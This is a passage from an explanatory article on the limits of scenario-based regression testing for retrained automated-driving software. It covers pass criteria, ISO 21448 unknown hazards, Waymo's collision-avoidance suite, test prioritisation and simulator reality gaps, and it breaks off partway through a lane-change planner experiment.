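# Can a fixed set of test scenarios show that a retrained AI system is still safe?

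## What is a scenario suite, and what would it have to prove about an update?

A scenario suite is a stored set of test situations that developers run on every candidate version of a system. In automated driving, a situation might be a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus or a car ahead braking hard on a wet road, and developers usually run it in a simulator. The suite becomes part of a release gate when the developer requires a version to meet set results before release. Software teams have long used this practice, called regression testing, and it looks well suited to updating the driving software of cars already in use, although it is harder to apply when the new software is a retrained neural network.

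The parts of a driving system that recognise objects, and in some designs the parts that choose the car's path, are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a large body of examples. To retrain the network, engineers add examples or change what the procedure rewards, then run the procedure again. Suppose the old version often missed motorcycles at dusk, and the engineers add ten thousand pictures of them. Ordinary training doesn't confine the change to motorcycles. Weights that help to recognise a motorcycle also help to judge how far away a van is, so that judgement can change too.

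When a programmer edits a line of code, a colleague can compare the old and new lines, find the places that depend on them and argue that the rest of the program behaves as before. Comparing two trained networks this way yields millions of small numerical differences, and no engineer can tell from them whether the car will now accept a shorter gap when it changes lanes. If part of the network is frozen during retraining, fewer numbers change, but engineers still can't interpret the ones that do, so they have to run the new version and watch what it does.

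### From a sentence to a runnable test

Every automated driving system has an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to work. ISO (2023) has published a standard for describing ODDs. In the example below, the ODD is motorways with at least two lanes in each direction, in daylight, at up to 130 km/h.

Within that domain, an automated car might come up behind a slower car and change lanes to pass it. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposed three levels of detail for describing such a situation, and most of the field now uses them. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "the automated car approaches a slower car in the right lane and moves into the left lane, where a third car is coming up from behind." A logical scenario expresses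 this as parameters with ranges. With invented numbers, the automated car drives at 100 to 130 km/h and the slower car at 60 to 90 km/h, with 40 to 120 metres between them, while the third car drives at 110 to 160 km/h and starts 20 to 150 metres behind the automated car. Developers can also attach probabilities to the ranges. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a single value. For example, the automated car drives at 120 km/h, 60 metres behind a slower car at 80 km/h, and the third car starts 50 metres behind the automated car at 140 km/h.

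Only concrete scenarios can be run, and one logical scenario contains any number of them. Testing every combination of just ten values for each of the five parameters above would take 100,000 runs.

A system can't pass or fail a run until someone has decided what counts as acceptable. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines a test case as a scenario together with pass/fail criteria. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (Steimle, Menzel and Maurer, 2021) divides a pass criterion into a metric, a threshold, and the period in which the threshold applies. For the lane change, the metric could be time to collision, which is the gap to the third car divided by the speed at which that gap is closing. The threshold could be three seconds, applied when the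 automated car crosses the lane marking.

Most such tests need to be closed-loop, meaning that the system's own actions change what happens next. Suppose the old version moves out at once, at a steady 120 km/h. The third car is gaining at 20 km/h and would need nine seconds to close the 50-metre gap, so the run passes. The retrained version starts from identical values but brakes to 90 km/h over two seconds before moving out. By then the third car is about 31 metres away and gaining at 50 km/h. That leaves 2.2 seconds, and the run fails. An open-loop test, such as replaying a recording made with the old version, would miss this failure because the third car's recorded position stays the same whatever the new version does.

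### Why driving turned from distance to scenarios

Manufacturers used to show that driver assistance was safe by driving many test kilometres. Menzel and colleagues considered this economically unacceptable for higher levels of automation. Serious crashes are so rare that a fleet would have to drive an enormous distance to demonstrate a low rate of them, a problem for which Steimle and colleagues repeat an older name, the "approval trap". Testers would also learn little from much of that distance. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) points out that a mature system is unlikely to fail on an empty road, so testers learn more per run from harder cases.

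The hopes for scenario testing are reasonable. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) write in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* that simulation can put a system through many scenarios "rapidly and safely". Concrete values make each run reproducible. Scenario descriptions don't depend on the technology of the car under test, so one library can be used for successive versions of a car and for cars from competing makers. Myers and Saigol wrote their scoring rules as scripts that fit the frameworks programmers already use for automatic tests. The scripts work on logged data, so a tester who changes a criterion can usually rescore old runs without repeating them. Engineers can therefore find out that a retrained car's margin in the lane change has dropped from nine seconds to 2.2 before anyone drives it on a road.

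How far such results reach depends on assumptions, which Neurohr and colleagues collected by going through the testing process step by step. They list 16 considerations for which a developer needs evidence before scenario tests can support an approval. For learned systems the most troublesome is probably smoothness. Testers run the lane change with the third car at 50 metres and again at 60, see two passes and conclude that 55 metres would pass as well. The conclusion holds if small changes in the situation bring small changes in behaviour. But machine-learned perception can misclassify an object after a minor change in its input, so Neurohr and colleagues warn against taking smoothness for granted. (Comparison between versions tempts people into a similar assumption, that a small change in the training data brings a small change in the driving.)

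Other items on the list concern the suite itself. Choosing a finite set of values from continuous ranges leaves gaps, and a rare but critical combination may fall in one of them. Developers have to show that their classes of scenario cover the whole space of situations or justify each omission, and they have to validate the simulator. They also have to keep the suite current, since new kinds of vehicle or new traffic rules can make a complete set incomplete. They must also justify how they add up the results, because a system that passes 99.9% of lane changes may crash in one of every thousand. Neurohr and colleagues observe that the share of runs passed may be adequate for a comfort function but a poor measure for a safety goal.

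### Four claims about an update

A developer's report that an update passed can support any of four claims, which require very different evidence.

The most modest claim is that known faults have not returned. If an earlier version pulled out in front of a fast car, the developer stores that situation and tests every later version on it. A pass is good evidence if the criterion would catch the fault and the suite includes close variants of the original situation. The variants are needed because a fault that used to appear with the third car 50 metres back could return with that car at 45 metres.

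The next claim is that the new version does no worse than the old one on the suite. To test this, the developer runs both versions with the same scenarios, simulator and criteria, and compares the results case by case. Totals aren't enough, because they can be equal when the new version fails a scenario the old one passed and passes one the old one failed. The result applies only to the scenarios in the suite.

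The two remaining claims are about the road, and they require a different kind of evidence. Myers and Saigol distinguish prescriptive rules from risk-based ones. "Never cause a collision while everyone else behaves reasonably" is prescriptive, so a single run that breaks it reveals a design flaw, and the whole system fails. But if the third car accelerates wildly just as the automated car moves out, even a good system may crash sometimes, so testers need to measure how often it crashes and how badly. One run yields a severity score that means little until testers combine it with many others. In Myers and Saigol's worked example, the tolerable rate of a severe outcome is one in 10 million runs, and 10 million runs without one are still too few to show that the system meets that rate. Two severe outcomes in that many runs would not prove the system unsafe either. A gate that blocks a version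 only when a test goes wrong therefore treats the version as safe until somebody shows otherwise.

To claim that the failure rate in use lies below a stated bound, a developer needs the operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. The tests within each kind must follow real frequencies too, or the developer must correct for the difference. The arithmetic in Myers and Saigol is short:

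$$\text{tolerable share of failing runs} = \frac{\text{tolerable failures per hour}}{\text{encounters per hour}}$$

If the regulator tolerates one serious crash of this type in 10 million hours, and the car meets the overtaking situation twice an hour, it may fail in at most one such encounter in 20 million. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) points out that how often a car meets a situation depends partly on its own strategic decisions, such as its choice of route. A retrained version that overtakes four times an hour instead of twice would have to fail half as often per manoeuvre to keep the same crash rate. A suite that runs each scenario once per version would not detect the increase in overtaking.

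The strongest claim is that the overall risk is acceptable. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a failure rate alone is not enough, because ten scraped bumpers and ten deaths are the same number of failures. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe multiplying exposure, crash probability and consequences for each scenario, then adding up the results for all scenarios in the ODD. Someone then has to choose what to compare the total with. One common criterion is that the system must cause less injury and death than state-of-the-art human-driven vehicles. Another is that a new system must be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. European approval rules refer to freedom from "unreasonable risk" and to a competent, careful driver, and Op den Camp and de Gelder treat translating those terms into numbers as unfinished work.

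Regulators do not expect test results alone to show that an updated system is still safe. A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). When the forum considered the drafts in March, Japan's representative explained that they rely less on strict pass/fail criteria than on the maker's safety management, monitoring in service and the safety case, according to the session record at GlobalAutoRegs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

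These claims get progressively broader, but proving a broader one does not automatically prove the narrower ones. For example, a new version could stay within a limit on its failure rate and still bring back an old fault, if that fault is rare enough.

### Hazards that nobody has listed

A sum over scenarios can include only the scenarios that somebody has identified. Putze and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the probability of harm by adding up every known chain that leads from a triggering condition, through dangerous behaviour and a dangerous event, to the harm. They state explicitly that the bound assumes harm arises in no other way.

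ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers what such a sum leaves out, which is danger from systems in which nothing has broken. The sensors and computers work as specified, but the car still misjudges the situation. A badly retrained network fits that description. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour, which gives four areas: known safe, known unsafe, unknown unsafe and unknown safe. The lane change ahead of a third car is known safe if the system handles it. If heavy spray hides the third car from the sensors and the developers know this, the scenario is known unsafe, and they can change the function or restrict the ODD. An unknown unsafe scenario might involve a car transporter with a vehicle loaded backwards on its upper deck, which the network mistakes for oncoming traffic and which nobody thought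 to test. Many other odd loads are unknown safe, because the system handles them correctly even though no developer has listed them.

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) describes what the standard requires. Developers must explicitly evaluate the risk from known scenarios. For unknown hazardous scenarios, they must show "with sufficient confidence" that the remaining risk meets the acceptance criteria, and the standard points to statistical testing for this. It also cautions that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Halving the number of unknown hazardous scenarios therefore does little to reduce risk if the common and deadly ones remain.

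The standard is less exact about how to meet the demand. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 methods in the standard for evaluating the remaining risk. Putze and colleagues found that the standard's clauses on risk evaluation and validation strategy never require a developer to quantify risk. They also found that it does not define "hazardous behaviour", although much of its vocabulary depends on that term. Two developers could both comply and mean quite different things by sufficient confidence.

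A stored suite contains only known scenarios, but retraining can change whether any scenario, known or unknown, is safe. If the new version mishandles the lane change ahead of a fast car, a known safe scenario has become a known unsafe one, and the suite can show it. The old version may also have handled the backward-facing car on the transporter without anyone having considered the case. If the retrained network misreads that car, an unknown safe scenario has become an unknown unsafe one, and the new version can still pass every stored test. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), ISO 21448 requires developers to plan before release for monitoring in the field, partly to check whether their estimate of the remaining risk was right. That monitoring begins only once the update is on the road.

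## How are scenarios chosen, simulated and turned into a release decision?

Developers draw test scenarios from crash records, recorded driving, experts' lists, systematic combinations of parameters and the failures of earlier versions. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published an unusually detailed account of how it does this. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the tests the company ran before its cars drove without anyone behind the wheel in San Francisco and central Phoenix.

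### Where the scenarios come from

Crash records contain the rare events that matter most, and Waymo's engineers compare their scenario library with American national crash databases to check that it includes every known type of collision. But the databases rely on police reports and crash investigations, so they contain little about the seconds before impact and seldom include some kinds of crash. They also mostly reflect human drivers' mistakes. People rarely mistake a car carried on a transporter for oncoming traffic, for example, so engineers are unlikely to get the idea for that test from crash records.

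Recorded driving supplies some of the missing detail. In naturalistic driving studies, people drive cars fitted with cameras and sensors, which record near misses as well as crashes. Waymo's own cars also record the traffic around them. Engineers take realistic speeds and accelerations from these recordings. But urgent conflicts are so rare that a fleet new to a city will record hardly any, so Kusano and colleagues looked for conditions that could lead to one. Waymo's cars met eight to nine times as many pedestrians in San Francisco and central Phoenix as around suburban Chandler, where the service already ran. Crowds of more than 20 were 50 times as common in San Francisco as around Chandler. The engineers therefore added scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd into the car's path.

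Experts draw up scenarios from standards, regulations and their own experience. They can include situations that no camera has recorded, but only those they think of. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies, who reported that rare situations are hard to anticipate and that scenario databases may lack the variety of real traffic. None described an established way to decide when a collection of scenarios is complete enough.

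Combining parameters systematically depends less on imagination. Waymo's engineers use a description language that covers types of road user, where each one starts and ends, traffic signals, road features and manoeuvres. They discard combinations that the ODD rules out or that can't produce a conflict, such as two oncoming cars that both turn right. This method misses any scenario involving something the language has no term for. An optimiser or a generative model can instead pick combinations for being dangerous, but one engineering manager told Song and colleagues that these may hardly ever occur.

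The obvious scenarios for checking that known faults have not returned are those in which earlier versions failed. They cover only what those versions got wrong, and they make good tests only if engineers can reproduce the failure. A system tester in the interviews described critical failures that occur intermittently and are hard to reproduce under identical conditions. The developer can store the scenario, but a later pass is weak evidence that the fault is gone if the faulty version usually passed too.

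Waymo measured what its own mix of sources had missed. After a test driver had taken over from the system, engineers simulated what would have happened without the intervention. They reviewed 419 collisions from these simulations in which another road user had started the conflict. The library had no counterpart for 106 of them, about a quarter, and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways. The engineers added scenarios for the missing cases.

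### From the library to concrete tests

Waymo's collision avoidance tests cover only conflicts that another road user starts, for instance by running a red light. Other tests have to show whether the car starts conflicts itself and whether it copes with a broken sensor.

For San Francisco and central Phoenix, engineers started from the Chandler library. They removed scenarios specific to roundabouts and faster roads, which the new ODD excluded, and added ones with double-parked delivery trucks and with scooter riders who suddenly leave a crosswalk. They then turned each situation into concrete tests by deciding which details matter. When a car pulls out of a driveway, the conflict happens in the nearest lane, so Kusano and colleagues expect the same result whether the road has two lanes or five. Parked cars that hide the driveway matter, so the tests vary them, along with speeds and accelerations.

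This selection keeps the suite manageable, since testing every possible appearance of every object could make it hundreds or thousands of times larger. Waymo relies on separate perception tests to show that results for one object carry over to others that look different. But the decision to ignore a detail depends partly on how engineers expect the system to behave. They have some reason to leave out the far lanes if they have seen earlier versions ignore them, even though a retrained network might react to something there.

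The choice of tests also depends on the yardstick, which is a model of a human driver. Waymo calls it NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", because it represents a driver who is sober and already looking at the road user who is about to cause trouble. No real driver is always that attentive. Waymo's researchers fitted the model's response time to recordings of human drivers, as a straight line:

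$$t_{\text{response}} = a + b \cdot t_{\text{build-up}}$$

Here the build-up time is how long the surprising event takes to unfold, so the model responds faster to a sudden swerve than to a slow drift. Lowering $a$ makes the model respond faster and the test stricter, and Waymo uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than with vehicles. Once the model has responded, the simulation tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever ends best, whereas a human driver would have to choose without knowing the outcome. An earlier Waymo study put the model in place of the driver who had to respond in reconstructions of real fatal crashes, and found that it prevented 84% of the serious injury risk.

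A scenario that this model always passes or always fails can't distinguish a quick driver from a slow one. To check the mix, engineers run the model with several response times and test statistically whether its failure rate in each group of scenarios differs between response times. If a group shows no significant difference, they add scenarios. The resulting suite is good at distinguishing sharp emergency reactions from mediocre ones.

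This approach is less suited to catching a car that fails in situations any attentive person could handle. Kusano and colleagues argue that adding easy tests would not change the score, because the car and the human-driver model would both pass. That is reasonable if the car struggles in the same situations as a slow human driver. But a retrained network may fail to recognise a pedestrian whom the model easily avoids. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that such failures can happen and rely on other methods to catch them, including simulated deployments, in which the new software drives through large amounts of recorded traffic.

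Most of the tests start as sensor recordings from a closed track, where trained staff act out the conflict with real vehicles or mannequins. Engineers can shift the other road users in the recording or change their speed, turning a manoeuvre that was safe to stage into an emergency. They build fully synthetic tests for high speeds and for settings the track doesn't have. The candidate release then drives each scenario in a simulator that runs its perception, prediction and planning software together. A simulator that doesn't run in real time could let the software react faster than it would in a car, so Waymo delays each module by its 95th-percentile running time on the road.

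### What counts as good enough

Waymo counts collisions and serious-injury events. A collision is any contact with another road user, except when the automated car is standing still or the impact affects only its rear. To identify serious-injury events, engineers calculate the probability that somebody suffers an injury that is serious or worse (level 3 or higher on a standard medical scale). An event counts if that probability reaches 5% in a crash between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot, or 10% for any other pedestrian, a cyclist or a motorcyclist.

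The suite for San Francisco and Phoenix held over 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. Engineers sorted them into 35 safety groups by type of conflict and type of road user, and also into two broad groups, one for vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. With $C$ for the number of collisions and $S$ for the number of serious-injury events, the car has to meet two conditions in every group $g$:

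$$C_{\text{car}}(g) \le C_{\text{model}}(g) \quad \text{and} \quad S_{\text{car}}(g) \le S_{\text{model}}(g)$$

The candidate met the criteria. Grouping scenarios prevents a strong result with cars from hiding a weak one with cyclists, but gains and losses within a group still cancel out. Suppose a group has 400 scenarios and the model driver collides in 40 of them. An old release that collides in 25 would pass, and so would a retrained one that collides in 35. Because releases are compared with the model driver, a pass doesn't by itself show that the new version does no worse than the old one on the suite.

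Waymo makes that comparison separately, and the results can be hard to interpret. In one group of pedestrian-crossing scenarios, the candidate collided more often than the previous release. Engineers found that it braked early and hard where the old release had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. Measured against the model driver, whose reactions also changed with the car's new behaviour, the difference was a single collision. The engineers judged the new behaviour more cautious, and since the group still met the criteria, they changed nothing. They may well have been right, but a strict rule against doing worse on the suite would have blocked the release.

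The results don't give a crash rate either. Kusano and colleagues don't attach real-world frequencies to the scenarios, and they write that they aren't trying to estimate an overall crash rate. The claim about the failure rate in use therefore needs other evidence.

### Running only part of the suite

Waymo allows several weeks for this evaluation. A carmaker that sends frequent over-the-air updates to many models may have much less time, so its engineers have to decide which tests to run first and which to leave out. In *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026) studied that choice for two driver-assistance functions, adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, with seven simulated vehicles and 22 driving scenarios. They dropped lane-keeping tests in scenarios that hardly exercise the function, leaving 224 tests that take about 59 hours to run.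 A car fails a test if it comes within 20 metres of the vehicle ahead or strays more than a metre from the centre of its lane. The original software passed every test.

The researchers then wrote five updates that deliberately changed the controllers, two for cruise control and three for lane keeping. A car owner might install any, all or none of them. Counting the original software, the study treats this as three versions of cruise control and four of lane keeping, which gives 11 combinations besides the all-original one. But the researchers tested the updates one at a time, so they did not examine how a cruise-control update and a lane-keeping update work together.

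Their ranking method, CRISP, uses the old software's test results to rank tests by how close each run came to breaking a requirement. If the car never came closer than 25 metres to the vehicle ahead, its margin was 5 metres, and that test goes before one with a margin of 30 metres. For comparison, the researchers also tried random order and an established method that starts with the tests in which output signals jump abruptly. They scored each order from 0 to 1, with higher scores for putting failing tests earlier. The last column of the table concerns skipping tests, and its counts are calculated from the percentages that Bombarda and colleagues report.

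| Update | Failing tests | Smallest margin first | Abrupt signals first | Random order | Failures missed with the most skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: 10% of braking force | 46 of 133 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 7 of 46 |
| Cruise control: half the following distance, weaker braking | 23 of 133 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 1 of 23 |
| Lane keeping: 10% of steering | 33 of 91 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 6 of 33 |
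| Lane keeping: plans 7 steps ahead instead of 30 | 25 of 91 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 17 of 25 |
| Lane keeping: a tenth of the road-curvature signal | 7 of 91 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0 of 7 |

Ranking by margin scored 0.74 on average, compared with 0.69 for ranking by abrupt signals and 0.49 for random order. Ranking by abrupt signals would be the better choice for a developer who only wants to know quickly whether anything fails. It found the first failure after 1.6 tests on average, while ranking by margin took 3.0 and random order took 5.3. Ranking by margin was slower than random order when the update halved the following distance, needing nine tests to find a failure instead of about three.

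Ranking the tests doesn't weaken the claim as long as the developer runs all 224 before release. If one near the top fails, that is enough to stop the update without running the rest.

Skipping is different. For each scenario $s$, CRISP compares the margins $f$ of the seven vehicles under the old software:

$$\Delta(s) = \max f - \min f$$

If this spread is no larger than a chosen threshold, engineers run only the vehicle with the smallest margin and use its result for the other six. On a replica of the Pacific Coast Highway, the margins differed by only 0.94, so with a threshold of 5 the pickup truck represented all seven vehicles. The highest thresholds saved roughly 26% of the running time for cruise control and 30% for lane keeping. Low thresholds missed no failures in the cruise-control updates, but the researchers found no threshold that achieved this for lane keeping. The worst result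 was for the shorter planning horizon, where skipping runs missed 17 of 25 failures, even though the study counted a skipped failure as found whenever the vehicle run in its place failed.

A developer who skips tests can no longer claim that the new version does no worse on the whole suite. Any conclusion about the skipped tests assumes that vehicles that behaved alike under the old software still behave alike under the new. If a skipped test reproduces a past fault, the developer has no direct evidence that the fault has not returned.

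The controllers in this study calculate each steering or braking command by predicting the car's motion a few steps ahead. They are not neural networks, and the updates changed known parameters. Even so, shortening the planning horizon was enough to make the old margins a poor guide. Retraining can change behaviour in less orderly ways, so old margins are probably an even poorer guide for retrained systems, although the study did not test that.

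### How far the simulator can be trusted

All these results come from simulators. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) maps 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality and distinguishes two ways a test verdict can be wrong. If the simulation is easier than real driving, a car passes tests that it would fail on the road, which gives its developers false confidence. If the simulation is harder, developers get false alarms and spend time on faults that don't exist.

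Sensor responses to reflections, surface materials and difficult light are hard to simulate. *Demonstrating a Scenario-Based Safety Assurance Framework in Practice* (2025), a study of automated truck docking, concluded that its simulator could not adequately test a camera in low, slanting sunlight, because lens flare depends on the coating and shape of the real lens. Even if a simulated image looks like a photograph to a person, the two can produce different activity inside a neural network, and therefore different driving. The practitioners whom Song and colleagues interviewed judged simulators by purpose, since one that is good enough for testing path planning may be unsuitable for testing perception.

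A better camera model can't fix errors in how simulated road users behave. If simulated drivers always brake to let the automated car in, its lane changes look safer than they are, and if they only repeat a recording, they don't react to the car at all. Waymo's tests avoid part of this problem by leaving out some collisions. If the automated car swerves and is then hit by a vehicle that had no part in the original conflict, Kusano and colleagues don't count the collision, because they would have to estimate how that other driver reacts.

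Errors in vehicle dynamics matter most when the outcome is close. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h might start to brake at full force 13 metres from a pedestrian. If the simulator assumes a deceleration of 8 m/s², the simulated car stops after 12.1 metres. If the real road allows only 7 m/s², the real car needs 13.8 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 12 km/h.

The software under test may also differ from the software in the car. An engineer told Song and colleagues that a network can behave differently after developers compress and convert it for the vehicle's smaller computer. The version drivers receive could therefore fail a scenario that the network passed before conversion.

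Some simulators also give different results when nothing has changed. In Waymo's simulator, the order in which software modules receive one another's messages can vary from run to run. Kusano and colleagues ran the evaluation about ten times with the same software. In 95% of cases, a safety group's score changed by no more than 1.5% of the group's scenarios for collisions and 0.6% for serious-injury events. The 13,000 scenarios are split into 35 groups averaging about 370 each, so 1.5% is five or six collisions. That variation matters little if the car does much better than the model driver, but when two releases are compared, a few extra collisions in one group may be noise. Repeating the runs averages out this noise but not an error in the sensor model, which is present in every run.

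Waymo checks the simulator by reproducing about 70 scenarios on a test track, with the candidate software in control and mannequins as pedestrians and cyclists. The company requires the simulation to produce at least as many collisions as the track tests. In most scenarios, the simulated car must also be level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment, so that the simulation doesn't overstate how well the car brakes. Kusano and colleagues conclude that the simulator gives a conservative estimate of collisions.

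They don't report how often track and simulator agreed on the same scenario, which would be more informative than the totals. With four collisions on the track and five in simulation, the condition on collisions would hold even if no scenario led to a collision in both. The check also uses only targets that the car can hit without hurting anyone or suffering major damage, so it includes no conflicts with other vehicles, which make up 52% of the suite.

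The docking study gives more detail on a much smaller problem. An automated truck with a trailer reversed up to a loading dock 50 times in simulation and 10 times as a 1:14 scale physical model, always from the same starting position. Another 200 simulated and 17 physical trials started from varied positions. After adjusting for scale, the sideways errors at the dock were similar, but the stopping errors were larger in simulation, perhaps because the simulated truck had the momentum of a full-size vehicle. The paths deviated from the plan in the same places, at the start and at the turn, but the size of the deviation at the turn differed. These results support using the simulator to study steering, with some correction. They are weak evidence about a full-size truck because the comparison didn't include one.

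*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) examines which errors matter most, using hundreds of matched tests with a small car on indoor tracks. Some tests were purely simulated and some were fully physical. In others, the real car drove on simulated sensor data, or on its own sensor data with virtual obstacles added. Pure simulation understated how much real driving varies, and some failures did not carry over from one setting to another. Differences in what the car perceived changed its behaviour more than differences in how it moved, so testing a real vehicle on simulated images leaves the larger source of error in place.

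Even close agreement would support the simulator only under the conditions compared. It can't show that the suite contains the right scenarios, that the pass criterion is sound or that the tests reflect how often situations occur on the road. Retraining can also change which simulator errors matter, as the 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues points out. For example, the new network might rely on slightly wrong shadows in the simulator that the old one ignored. A comparison made with the old version would not reveal this. Kusano and colleagues describe Waymo's track check as part of starting driverless operation in each new area, not as part of each later update. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for methods to work out which comparisons a developer must repeat after a change, so that developers don't have to choose between repeating all of them and repeating none.

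### From test results to a release

Companies turn such results into a release decision in different ways. Practitioners interviewed by Song and colleagues mentioned requirements, coverage targets, test mileage, certification and engineering experience, and admitted that time and money also limit how much they test. Waymo (2025) wrote that the industry had no consensus on how to judge whether a system is ready.

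The company's own proposal, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), sets out twelve criteria for approving a release, and collision avoidance testing is only one of them. Others deal with hazard analysis, cybersecurity, traffic rules, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and cars that stop where they shouldn't. Another compares the predicted number of collisions per million miles, at each level of severity, with a human benchmark, and checks whether the prediction has worsened since earlier releases. It draws on real and simulated collisions from testing and past operation. If any part of this process supports a claim about the failure rate in use, it is this criterion rather than the scenario suite.

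The description of the test has also changed since 2022. Kusano and colleagues required the car to do at least as well as the model driver in every group. Favarò and colleagues describe scoring each scenario as better than, equal to or worse than a reference, such as NIEON, then adding up the scores by group and applying a minimum passing score that varies between groups. They generalised their text so that other companies could use it, so the new wording may not reflect a change in practice. They publish no targets, so outsiders can't tell whether the test has become harder or easier to pass.

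*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) already described monitoring a release on the road to check whether it meets the metrics its approval was based on. The 2025 paper adds an explicit list of criteria and explains who decides. The specialist responsible for each method reports on the candidate, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides whether to approve it.

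The board also decides how the release enters service. It can exclude dense fog from the ODD, introduce the software to part of the fleet first, cap total mileage or allow more driving in one city than in another. Such limits reduce the expected harm without improving the car. For example, if a release caused one serious crash per 5 million miles (an invented rate), we would expect 0.2 serious crashes under a cap of one million miles and two over 10 million miles.

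No criterion formally outranks the others, and Favarò and colleagues write that a single failing indicator seldom decides whether a release goes ahead, although single events have blocked deployments in the past. By this account, a poor score on Waymo's collision avoidance suite informs a judgement but does not automatically stop the release, so the suite is not strictly a release gate. The judgement can draw on more evidence than a suite provides, but it is harder for outsiders to check without published targets.

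Part of that evidence comes from earlier releases. Favarò and colleagues allow data from previously approved versions to count towards a new one if those versions "remain behaviorally relevant", and note that reliance on this data may depend on how much has changed. Most of the old mileage may still apply if an update only corrects a map, but developers who retrain a perception network have to establish how much of it still applies.

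## Do tests that the old version passed still say anything about the new one?

Stored tests have the same problem as old mileage. Engineers add a scenario to the suite because it was difficult for the version they had at the time. After retraining, the car may behave so differently that the difficult moment never comes, and passing the test then proves very little. Even if every test still produces its difficult moment, the new version may do better in some scenarios and worse in others, while the developer sees only that the total score has gone up.

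### When the hazard never arises

In the motorway lane change, the pass criterion requires at least three seconds to collision when the automated car crosses the lane marking. Suppose a retrained version detects the third car approaching at 140 km/h and stays behind the slower car. It never crosses the marking, so the criterion never applies. A script that checks only for violations still records a pass. Staying in lane may have been the right decision, but the developer stored this scenario to test whether the car leaves enough room when it moves out, and this run doesn't show that. If the third car were ten metres further back, the same version might move out and leave too little room.

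*Re-Using Concrete Test Scenarios Generally Is a Bad Idea* (Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller, 2020) begins with a similar case. An automated car changes lanes into the gap between two others and comes too close to one of them. Engineers modify the planner to fix this, then repeat the test. The planner now rejects the gap as too narrow, so the car stays in its lane. The fault may be gone, or it may persist in slightly wider gaps, and the old test can't show which.

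An update can also remove the hazard from a test by accident. *How AI helps Keeping Scenario Tests Aligned With Their True Purpose*, a page from Foretellix, which makes testing tools for automated driving, describes a test based on a recording. The automated car drives at 60 km/h and another car merges about 10 metres ahead of it. A later release drives the same stretch at 80 km/h. After five seconds it is 28 metres further along than in the recording, so the other car merges behind it. The new release passes without having to handle a car merging in front of it. Foretellix calls this "intent drift". The company is developing a product to detect it and gives no figures on how often it happens, but the example doesn't depend on whether the product works.

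A test replayed from an old recording can also fail a good update. Replayed vehicles can't react, as *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) points out, so any departure from the original drive makes the interaction unrealistic. If the new version brakes earlier than the car in the recording did, the recorded vehicle behind it can't slow down in response and may hit it. *AETHER* (2026), which presents a simulator built from recorded scenes, reports that replay evaluation systematically counts such collisions as the planner's fault.

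Replay is more dependable when engineers test a single component on its own. *Scenario-Based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) gives the example of traffic-light detection. Engineers feed recorded camera images to the old and new detectors, and if one reports red where the other reports green, they have found a possible fault. The comparison is fair because both detectors receive the same images, but it doesn't show how the car would drive with the new detector.

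### Three versions of one lane-change planner

Hauer and colleagues then measured how well tests carry over from one version to another. In their experiment the car still changes lanes every time, so the tests don't become empty as they did in the opening example, but their difficulty changes.

The logical scenario has only two vehicles, and the automated car has to move into the lane behind the other one. Five parameters vary: the speeds of the two cars (80 to 130 km/h each), the other car's starting position and starting time, and the moment at which the automated car receives the command to change lanes. The researchers left out perception, so the planner always knew where the other car was.

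Version A plans to keep a time gap of 0.5 seconds to other vehicles, and version B plans to keep 1.2 seconds. Version C plans with the same gap as B, but its speed controller is gentler and takes longer to slow the car to the planned speed. An engineer might choose such a controller for passengers' comfort.

For each version, a genetic algorithm searched for the scenario with the smallest safety margin. It ran 20 scenarios, bred new ones from those with the smallest margins, and continued for 20 generations, which makes 400 simulated runs per version. The margin is

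$$m = \min_{t}\,\bigl[d(t) - d_{\text{safe}}(t)\bigr]$$

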